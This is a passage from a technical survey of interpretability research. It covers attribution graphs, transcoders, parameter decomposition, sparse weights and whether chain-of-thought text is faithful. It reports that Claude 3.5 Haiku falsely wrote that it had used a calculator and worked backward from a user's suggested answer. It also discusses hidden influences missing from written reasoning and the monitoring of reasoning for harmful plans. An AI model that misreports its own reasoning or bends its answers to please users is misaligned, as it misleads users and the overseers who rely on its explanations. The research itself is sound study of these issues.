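Lindsey and colleagues also used the graphs to check Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning on three maths problems. The first was to find the square root of 0.64. The graph included a step for the square root of 64, so the model computed the number it wrote.

In the second problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. This doesn't prove that the answer was a pure guess, because the error terms hide part of the computation.

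The third problem required multiplying the same cosine by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that this number came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to get a cosine that would lead to the user's answer.

Suppressing the latents for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model always reached the correct result, although its reasoning sometimes expressed doubt.

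Changing the suggestion is the stronger test of whether the model depended on it, because this experiment doesn't require a transcoder. The graph describes how the model used the suggestion, but it can't explain why the model attended to it, since the attention patterns are fixed. The researchers also chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, so the results don't show that the method could detect backward reasoning when researchers don't already expect it.

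### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from the successes, and the researchers warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Shi and colleagues point out that this one-quarter figure can't be compared with other measures of what is unexplained, because each counts something different. One common measure is the transcoder's prediction error relative to the size of the MLP outputs. Averaged over layers, this error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

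The graph's completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. Its replacement score is the share of path strength from the prompt to the output that passes through no error terms. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 but replacement was only 0.61, so 39% of the path strength passed through error terms, the unexplained part of the computation.

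A rough calculation can explain the difference. If 80% of every node's input comes from explained sources, about $0.8^n$ of the strength of paths with $n$ steps avoids error terms. Paths in another example graph averaged 2.3 steps, which gives 0.60. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost as high, at 0.78, but paths averaged 3.7 steps. This gives 0.40, close to the measured replacement score of 0.37. The path lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the match may be partly luck. If the rule holds, only about 11% of the strength of ten-step paths would avoid error terms, even with 80% of each node's input explained.

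Errors also build up when researchers use the tailored model to predict the result of an experiment. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the tailored model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they grew less similar in later layers. The sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalization is the cause, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the tailored model doesn't.

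The graphs were better at predicting which latents would affect which others. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. Coarse statements such as "the Texas latents promote Austin" are therefore safer than precise ones about how strongly they promote it.

Some omissions don't appear as error terms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model took the letter B from the correct option, but not how it recognized that 1945 was correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three latents that mark correct answers. Kamath and colleagues later tried to trace such attention steps directly in their work on the sentence about Aunt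 Sally.

A graph also leaves out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates latents that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about a famous person, these latents are off, so the usual graph omits them. Comparing prompts about real and invented people revealed these latents.

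The method can fail completely on unusual text. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for a program that steals passwords, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

In 2026, other groups extended the tools. *CLT-Forge* is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing attribution graphs, and *DifFRACT* applies circuit tracing to an image generator. The 32 transcoders in *DifFRACT* had errors of 0.04 to 0.30 on the blocks that process the image, but only 0.001 to 0.011 on those that process the text prompt. The text blocks mostly pass information along, which makes them easier for a transcoder to imitate. A low average error across all blocks could therefore hide a poor description of the image blocks, which do most of the computation.

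### The same output by a different mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data may compute the outputs differently from the original model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in a network that computes absolute values with two neurons for each input:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs set to 1 and the rest to 0. The faithful solution needs three active latents on this example. The transcoder instead learned a single latent that activated on the whole example and produced all three outputs. This lowered the penalty for active latents, but the network itself had no such mechanism.

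The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the new latent adds $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated example, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If the first input falls to 0.9, the correct outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but this latent gives 0.9 for all three. From this latent alone, someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first input affects the second and third outputs.

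Olah also tried to fix this by training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. This removed the memorised example almost completely. In a real model, an exact match might be undesirable because some of those responses are interference from superposition. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and it doesn't show how often transcoders for language models make this mistake.

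Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in the network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this weakness with a two-layer network. The network's output is on only if exactly one of the inputs $a$ and $b$ is on and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is on. The first layer makes these two comparisons, and the second combines them. The transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents detected the combinations of all four inputs that turn the output on and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output.

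The training penalty favours such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, it depends on the length of all of a latent's writing directions joined into one long vector. If a latent writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, this vector is only $\sqrt4 = 2$ times as long. Using a separate latent for each of the four layers would incur about four times the penalty of one latent writing to one layer.

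This network has only 16 possible inputs, so the answers are easy to memorize and the network may exaggerate the problem. But the researchers also compared the two kinds of transcoder in Gemma 2 2B, using a passage from a standard software licence. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph suggested that general grammatical features worked together with some memorization. With a cross-layer transcoder, it suggested almost pure memorization. The true mechanism is unknown. However, changing the grammatical latents also had a similar effect on an invented licence, which suggests the model does use them.

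Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case with the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps, which makes the graph shorter but hides the reinforcement. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be a real shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku or a similarly compressed version of a longer route. The California experiment supports the intermediate step but doesn't settle what the direct edge represents.

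### From one prompt to others

Similar prompts can activate the same latents and still give different graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became more specialized as the transcoder grew. Grouping latents by hand hides this variation, because two graphs may both contain a group labelled "say *during*" even though the groups consist of different latents.

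The lookup latent for 6 and 9 generalizes well beyond the prompt on which Lindsey and colleagues found it. It was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model predicted 1995 as the year of publication. That is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

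Other mechanisms appear less consistently. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model sometimes picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, but they found latents for the planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack latents for some planned words.

A description that covers all prompts would need to use the fixed weights between latents, without activations from any particular prompt. In a large transcoder, most of these weights are hard to interpret. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so two latents can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found the weights much easier to interpret when they kept only the latents involved in addition. They also tried emphasizing connections between latents that are often active together. This removed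 many irrelevant connections, but it can also remove important ones, because a latent that always suppresses another is never active at the same time.

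## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt, but the rules for turning one feature into another are in the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. A transcoder describes those rules only indirectly, and it may compute the same outputs differently from the model. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into simple parts, only a few of which the model needs for any one input. If several small networks share a weight, a successful decomposition would recover what each contributes to it.

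Such a split is plausible because a model doesn't use all its weights on every input. A weight matrix multiplies an activation vector, and any part of the matrix whose input direction is perpendicular to that vector adds nothing to the output. The weights leading out of an inactive neuron also add nothing.

### What a decomposition has to satisfy

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the parts into which they decompose a model's weights. The parts must add up to the original weights. The model should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. Finally, removing the parts that the model doesn't need for an input, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output.

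They write each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Part $c$ measures how far the incoming vector points along $v_c$ and writes that amount in the direction $u_c$. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the parts don't capture, and training keeps it small.

A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part at every token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed). To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each part by

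$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength between nothing and full. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the $r_c$.

Bad decompositions can pass a much easier test, which is to remove all the unneeded parts at once and check the output. Suppose one part adds 5 points to "Rome" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unneeded, even though removing either one alone shifts the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a decomposition with a separate part for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text. This lookup table would pass the easier test perfectly, even though it has nothing to do with how the model works. It fails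 the stricter test because parts that belong to other texts then interfere.

### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues, who also built the disputed network with 50 neurons for 100 features, published the first method of this kind in early 2025. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much memory for larger models. It also required researchers to choose in advance how many parts would be active on an input. It estimated each part's importance from gradients, which often predict poorly what happens when a part is removed.

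Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They introduced the narrow parts $u_c v_c^\top$ and the learned importance estimates, and tested the estimates by drawing the $r_c$ at random. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that spread a computation over several layers. On language models, the random draws were a weak test because they rarely hit the combination of removals that does the most damage.

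The 2026 method, developed mainly at Goodfire, therefore adds an adversarial search, which adjusts the $r_c$ step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. It also penalizes each part according to how often the model needs it. The penalty for one part needed on half of all tokens is slightly larger than the total for two parts each needed on a quarter, which favours splitting a part that does two unrelated jobs.

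Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but the decomposition used only 9,972. On an average token, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%.

With all its parts at full strength and the remainder left out, the decomposed model had a prediction loss of 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. Random partial removals raised the loss to 2.84, and keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the parts classed as unneeded still contribute to the model's finer predictions.

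The adversarial search did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal.

Perfect resistance to such a search may be the wrong goal in a model with superposition. Suppose 10,000 idle parts each add 0.01 of interference with a random sign. Their total is typically about 1, but if a search removes only the negative ones, it rises to about 50. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the search in their evaluations use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the noise in a single text. The collapse after 160 steps therefore probably reflects real flaws in the decomposition, and they expect better methods could make it considerably more robust.

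### "The princess lost her crown"

The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts needed for this prediction in two ways. They found 150 parts with the adversarial search switched on, and six when they only checked the output with everything else removed. The table shows the probability of "her" when they kept each set and treated the remaining parts in three ways.

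| Parts kept | All others removed | Others weakened at random | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts form two pathways. In the first, which starts at "princess", attention in the last layer carries information about femaleness to the position of "lost". The second starts at "lost" and promotes pronouns through the third layer's MLP block. Removing the last part of the first pathway from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The six parts also gave "her" when the prompt was about a lady instead of a princess.

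The six-part account is still badly incomplete. It leaves out the parts that favour other words, so it predicts "her" more confidently than the model does. When some of those parts are active without the ones that counteract them, the prediction fails.

In a second example, the full model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing the second layer's attention output at the last position lowers this to 0.015, so the model depends on that step. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same step from their circuit for this prediction. The probability of ">" fell to about 0.02 under the adversarial search but stayed at about 1.000 when all parts outside the circuit were removed, so the gentler test again failed to detect the dependence.

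Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects many published circuits, since most circuit searches don't test other combinations of removals. They infer this from their own graphs. A circuit that fails the adversarial test may still contain the main pathways. In the princess example, the two most influential pathways in the 150-part graph were almost exactly the ones in the six-part graph. The larger graph is also incomplete, since the worst combination of removals lowered "her" to 0.443.

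The bracket prediction also allows a simple check for redundancy. Removing one influential MLP part lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The single removals divided the odds of ">" by about 6.4 and 3.8. If the two contributions added in the logits, removing both would divide the odds by about 24, which is close to the measured factor of 25. The two parts therefore behave like additive contributions rather than a main route and its backup.

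### Attention parts that cross heads

Because the method splits a layer's attention matrices as a whole, a part can extend over several heads, and most attention parts in the four-layer model did. In the second layer, a single pair of parts, active on nearly every token, produced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, even though one head is the obvious candidate for attending to the previous token. When the researchers removed one of the two parts, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply. Removing any other similar part had no large effect.

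This is better evidence for attention spread across heads than the counts from replacement layers, because these parts belong to the model's own weights. The heads could still all be doing the same job. Bushnaq and colleagues compared what the heads read and write and found little more overlap than random matrices would have, which weakly suggests that the heads move different information.

Other parts did overlap in function. One pair detected "it" before verbs such as "is" or "seems". A second pair, which shared one part with the first, detected mainly "there" but also "it". Because the pairs' functions overlap only partly, it would be misleading to call them simply redundant or separate.

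### Different runs give different parts

If a model has one correct set of parts, repeated decompositions from different random starting points should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part from one run with the most similar part from another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts. With both directions taken together, it was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts.

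The runs clearly share structure but are far from identical. Ordinary transcoders for the same model agreed much better, averaging 0.81. When the researchers trained transcoders to match the model's final output instead of its activations in each layer, agreement fell to 0.44. The parameter method also trains on the final output, which may place fewer constraints on what it learns inside the network.

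Some of the disagreement could be harmless. If a mechanism acts on a two-dimensional space, it can be written as the sum of two narrow parts in many ways, and different runs may produce different ones. But comparing groups of parts raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32, although the researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully. They suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions, all faithful to the model, which would make the decomposition non-identifiable in the sense of Méloux and colleagues.

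The low similarity also weakens the evidence for one of the method's advantages, that it splits its parts less than transcoders do. Larger transcoders tend to split one latent into several narrower ones. In 57% of cases, a latent from a small transcoder had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large. For the parameter method, the figure was 2.7% after the same eightfold increase in available parts, but parts from different runs often don't match at all, which keeps this figure low. Stronger evidence is that the number of parts in use stayed about the same however many were available.

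Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, limit this freedom by tying each part to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrated the method on Qwen-3-8B, a far larger model, and used it to recover mechanisms behind the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. Because the method again depends on activation features, a mistaken feature could lead to a mistaken part.

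### Decomposing one task at a time

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation required by explaining the model only on chosen inputs. The method also trains on general text, because training on the chosen inputs alone would leave the parts arbitrary in directions those inputs never use, and removing a part could then damage the model on other inputs. The remainder $\Delta$ stays fully on for general text, but the adversarial search can remove it on the chosen inputs, so the parts must contain everything the model needs for those inputs.

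They applied this to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. This took about 7% of the computing used for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. Using only these parts, the model still predicted CSS fairly well, and its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried. The reduced model often just repeated "the" on English text and "count" on Python code.

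Many of the 1,638 parts also work on other text, so deleting all of them would damage more than the model's CSS predictions. Some are much more specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these more specific parts from the full model damaged its CSS predictions but left its predictions for other languages almost unchanged.

The strictest test used a 12-layer model that completes the Python code "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They swapped the writing directions within each pair and rescaled them, without changing the reading directions. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code. Its predictions hardly changed on most other text, even in unrelated places where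 it had predicted "np" or "pd" before.

The training objective doesn't reward success at such swaps, and the researchers tried only these two pairs. So the result is strong evidence that these parts link the names to their abbreviations in the model itself. Short memorized phrases are easy cases, though, and most knowledge is probably harder to isolate.

Two runs of the targeted method on these prompts in the four-layer model agreed well, especially in their reading directions. But the number of parts depends on the chosen inputs. The targeted decomposition used 77 parts for the two prompts, while the same prompts activated 1,708 parts in the full decomposition. Parts that always act together on the chosen inputs can merge into one, so the number of parts can't be taken as the number of mechanisms.

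### Interference weights

Superposition also creates connections that serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It calculates the transformer's virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one interpretable unit on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. The units are tokens, positions, transcoder latents and output scores.

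The direct connections from input tokens to output scores show where the problem comes from. With 4,096 tokens, there are about 16.8 million such connections, but the two matrices that determine them contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each connection separately. As it adjusts the useful ones, it also gives others values that don't reflect any pattern in the data. Turner and colleagues call such a connection, or virtual weight, an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

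For example, the model correctly predicts the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It usually has little effect because other paths through the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measured a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". A weight's size was generally an unreliable guide, although for a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to interpret.

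Reading one path on its own can be just as misleading. One latent responds to line breaks in code, but its largest direct inputs come from positions in the text. The attention path carries an almost equal and opposite signal about position, so the two add up to a nearly constant value. A researcher who looked only at the direct inputs might wrongly conclude that the latent tracks position.

Many virtual weights can be removed with little harm. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% lowered that probability by about 7%. But multiplying out the matrices had turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% still numbered about 50 million. In a random sample, nearly half of all virtual weights helped on average. So removing interference doesn't leave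 a readable diagram, at least with these units. Turner and colleagues think finding better units is more promising than finding better ways to filter the weights.

They chose a tiny model because measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation, so the percentages may not hold for large models. But their work supports Ameisen and colleagues' earlier suspicion that many of the strong connections between latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku are interference. A strong connection in the weights is not enough to show that a model uses it.

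### Training with few nonzero weights

Researchers can also train a model to have less tangled weights, rather than untangling them afterwards. Gao and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most weights to zero during training. They then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with a similar loss. Deleting a circuit alone severely damaged performance, which is evidence that the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

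Gao and colleagues could describe these circuits down to single neurons and attention channels. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually. The fraction was far lower in dense models, where one weight can contribute to many circuits.

According to Turner and colleagues' summary of the results, sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models improve the trade-off. A sparse model also doesn't directly explain the dense models people already use. Gao and colleagues experimented with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse one trained alongside it.

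Sparse weights don't guarantee a correct circuit either. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results, then presents four lines of evidence that the pruning can produce circuits that weren't present in the model. Drori warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance, a standard by which the six-part circuit for "her" would have scored very well.

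### Two planted routes to one answer

Even the adversarial test can miss redundant computation. In the earlier network with two French neurons, either neuron is enough. A decomposition can mark the first as needed and the second as unneeded. The first then always stays on, so removing any amount of the second changes nothing, and the decomposition passes. Marking both as needed would also pass, but the method penalizes every needed part, so the objective favours leaving out the second neuron.

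Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this with a small transformer that had two attention layers and was trained to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each layer learned to copy the number by itself. They had deliberately given the network two ways to produce the same answer.

They then looked for parts whose removal did little harm in the full network but clear harm in a circuit made only of the needed parts. Such a part must have a substitute outside the circuit. Many of the attention parts in the toy network were like this, so the decomposition had missed much of the redundant copying. The same check gave preliminary signs of missed mechanisms in the CSS decomposition, but none in the numpy and pandas decomposition.

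The check finds a backup route only when that route makes up for almost all of the loss. Missed routes are a particular problem for the targeted method, which puts them into the remainder without describing them. A full decomposition should still include the backup route's weights among its parts, since the parts must add up to almost the whole network, but the importance estimates may not connect those parts to the prompt.

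A researcher has to remove the known route from the full model to find out whether another exists. Vigouroux and Sharkey did this for the numpy and pandas completions. Deleting the parts specific to either phrase completely suppressed its completion and left other text almost unchanged. If the model had contained a second route that could produce "np" by itself, that completion should have survived.

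## The argument that written reasoning shows only one of many routes

A decomposition of a model's weights can pass its tests and still miss one of two routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought leave out routes too, because of the way transformers compute. The 2026 revision of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. A transformer computes in parallel, with many components working on the same input at once.
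2. Its representations are in superposition, so several features share the same dimensions.
3. Several internal routes can lead to the same answer.
4. A written chain of thought is a single sequence of steps, so it can capture at most one of these routes.

They conclude that the written reasoning typically omits factors that influenced the answer, and that larger models and other training methods are unlikely to change this.

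Many researchers rely on such texts. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It classified 21.7% as having methods or safety arguments that depend on the text being an accurate account of the model's computation. The true share may be much lower. A person who checked 100 of the papers disagreed with 10 of GPT-4o's classifications into this group, and a random sample of 100 should contain only about 22 papers that GPT-4o put there.

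### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning. First, each step must be causally relevant, so replacing it with its opposite should change the model's answer. Second, the conclusion must causally depend on the stated reasoning. Suppose a prompt about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm falsely hints that they add up to 32. If the model copies the 32 without mentioning the hint, its stated steps aren't the real reason for its answer. Third, the text must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound by the usual standards, such as those of logic.

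The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It calls the four conditions jointly necessary, but also says that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. The second position makes more sense, because an accurate report of a bad calculation is still accurate. In 2025, Barez and colleagues defined a faithful explanation as one that is procedurally correct and reflects the model's decision process. The revised definition instead requires the text to identify all causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate.

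They also concede that a faithful text need not report every internal computation. It can be an idealised causal model, which keeps only the important causes. This makes their conclusion harder to establish, because they have to show that the text omits something important, such as an active route that supplied half of the answer's lead, rather than an inactive backup head.

### Parallel routes in Llama 2

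The main evidence for parallel routes during written reasoning comes from *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested Llama 2 7B on puzzles about invented creatures, so that the model couldn't rely on remembered facts. A typical puzzle states that tumpuses are bright, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. The correct written reasoning is that Max is a lempus, therefore a tumpus, and therefore bright. After seeing six worked examples, the model wrote every step correctly on only 35.9% of the puzzles.

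Dutta and colleagues divided the writing into ten subtasks of three kinds: deciding what to write about next, copying a statement, and inferring a new one. Largely the same attention heads were used for all three. Depending on the subtask, the researchers could replace the outputs of 475 to 663 of the 1,024 heads with their averages, and the model kept 88 to 100% of its accuracy.

Among the remaining heads, they looked for those that write the answer to a subtask. They converted each head's output directly into token scores and checked whether the correct next token scored highest. Several heads usually passed. The researchers then traced back from each of these heads to the position it attended to most, then to the earlier heads that had written the information there.

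In one example, the model had written that Stella is an impus and that an impus is a jompus, and had to complete "Stella is". Three heads wrote the first piece of "jompus". Earlier in the network, four heads had collected it from the question and four from the reasoning the model had just written. In other subtasks, some heads followed the wrong reasoning and got the right word by coincidence, taking it from the worked examples, where it had played a different role.

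The study also found that the heads that write answers appear only from around layer 16, about halfway through the model's 32 layers. Earlier heads pass information between related words, such as "lempus" and "tumpus". A small classifier given the vectors of two words could best tell whether the puzzle linked them when the vectors came from layers 10 to 15.

This is good evidence that several heads supply the same word and get it from different places, but weaker evidence of redundancy. Dutta and colleagues left all the answer routes switched on because backup heads might have responded to a removal. They therefore didn't show that any route is enough alone, and the contributions may simply add up. They had already replaced about half of the heads with averages, so some of the remaining heads may have been compensating. The study didn't examine what the MLP blocks contribute.

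Dutta and colleagues conclude that the routes implement different algorithms. In the Stella example, however, both sets of heads copy the same fact, one from the question and the other from the model's own text, so the written step "Stella is jompus" describes both routes equally well. A single sentence can therefore be true of several routes if they differ only in where they copy the information from.

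### Checking the examples and citations

Barez and colleagues illustrate their argument with two calculations. For 24 ÷ 3, they suggest that a model might recall the result as a fact, find it in the multiplication table and compute it, all in parallel. The two papers they cite for this example are about addition. For the square root of 144, they suggest that a model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply an algorithm and match the problem to similar ones in its training data. They report no measurements of a model's internals for either calculation.

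Barez and colleagues add that Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning in a 2023 study, and that the model still answered 12. Even if this happened, it wouldn't show that the model has three routes. A model whose only route is to recall the square root directly from the question would also still answer 12. Barez and colleagues partly attribute the result to the Hydra effect, but that effect appeared when researchers removed layers inside a model. Deleting a sentence changes the model's input and leaves all its components intact.

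They also credit Dutta and colleagues with arguing that the visible text is at best a selective and often lossy projection of the internal computation. The study doesn't make that argument or test for superposition. It found that some attention heads read the answer from the written reasoning, which is partial evidence against the claim because it means the model was using its text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 is a better example of parallel routes, although the model described its method only after giving the answer.

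### Whether one text must leave routes out

The toy networks for detecting French showed that superposition by itself doesn't create several routes. Written reasoning can also still name a feature that is in superposition. For example, "This text is French" can be a correct report no matter how many other features share the same dimensions.

A text can also describe more than one route. Ameisen and colleagues described the parallel routes for 36 + 59 in a few ordinary sentences. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a model writes several separate attempts at a question, each started by its own control token, and then bases its answer on all of them. These attempts may not match the routes inside the network, but they show that text can present several lines of reasoning even though it is sequential. It is harder to establish whether a model has learned to report its own internal routes.

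If a text omits a route, it may be incomplete without being false. Suppose that recalling a fact adds 4 points to the score for "12" and matching a familiar pattern adds 2. The statement "I remembered that 12 × 12 is 144" leaves out the pattern, but a reader can correctly infer from it that disrupting the recall would lower the score. The statement "I worked out the root digit by digit" is false, and a reader who believed it would expect an effect from disrupting a calculation that never took place.

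Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in a table of failures, where they call a text that omits a shortcut "lossy, not false" and one that hides the influence of a hint "actively misleading". They count the explanation of 36 + 59 as lossy, but the attribution graph showed none of the carrying that the model described, so the explanation seems partly false as well as incomplete. Because the paper calls both kinds of failure unfaithful, readers can't tell from a high rate of unfaithfulness how many texts misdescribe the computation.

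Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, try to separate the two kinds with a measure called faithful@k, which considers *k* reasoning texts sampled for the same question instead of one. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the score of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, rose to almost 0.9 at 16 samples, while the scores of two other models rose less and stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference with two other kinds of hint, which used black squares and metadata.

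Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many of the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. It is also evidence against the argument from architecture, since a model that sometimes writes that it used a hint can evidently put that influence into words. But someone who reads only one text may still miss an influence that would have appeared in one of the other fifteen.

### Text that the model reads back

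A chain of thought can be a cause of the answer as well as a report, because each written token becomes part of the model's input. For a question $x$, a reasoning text $r$ and an answer $a$,

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

The last factor covers routes that start from the question and routes that pass through the text. If changing $r$ changes the answer, the text is one cause of the answer. The heads that collected "jompus" from the model's own reasoning are a small example of a route through the text. Pan and colleagues conclude from several studies that models often use both kinds of route at once, and that the two converge in later layers.

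The defenders' best answer builds on this causal role. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so some problems take too many steps to solve in one pass. The model has to write down intermediate results to solve these problems, so every successful route must use that text. The square root of 144 is a poor test because a model can easily find it without writing anything.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that written steps can be a necessary part of the computation in complex tasks. They argue that a model may reason through its text in one context and produce text without relying on it in another, so researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. This is sensible, but it weakens the original argument because the model uses the same parallel architecture for all these tasks. The architecture alone therefore can't determine whether a text is faithful.

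Even text that a model needs to reach its answer may not mean what it appears to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved additional problems when they first processed a row of dots, which helped cause the right answers but described nothing. In other experiments, models trained on corrupted reasoning performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Researchers therefore also have to check whether a model uses the meaning of its written steps.

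Other defenders argue that written reasoning can be useful without being faithful. A doctor can check a model's diagnosis against its textbook explanation, even if the model reached the diagnosis by matching similar cases. Barez and colleagues reply that such an explanation can invite too much trust and hide systematic errors. Their reply is convincing in the doctor's case, because the doctor may take the explanation as the model's real reason. It is weaker against people who monitor models for harmful plans, because they only need the text to contain some evidence of a plan.

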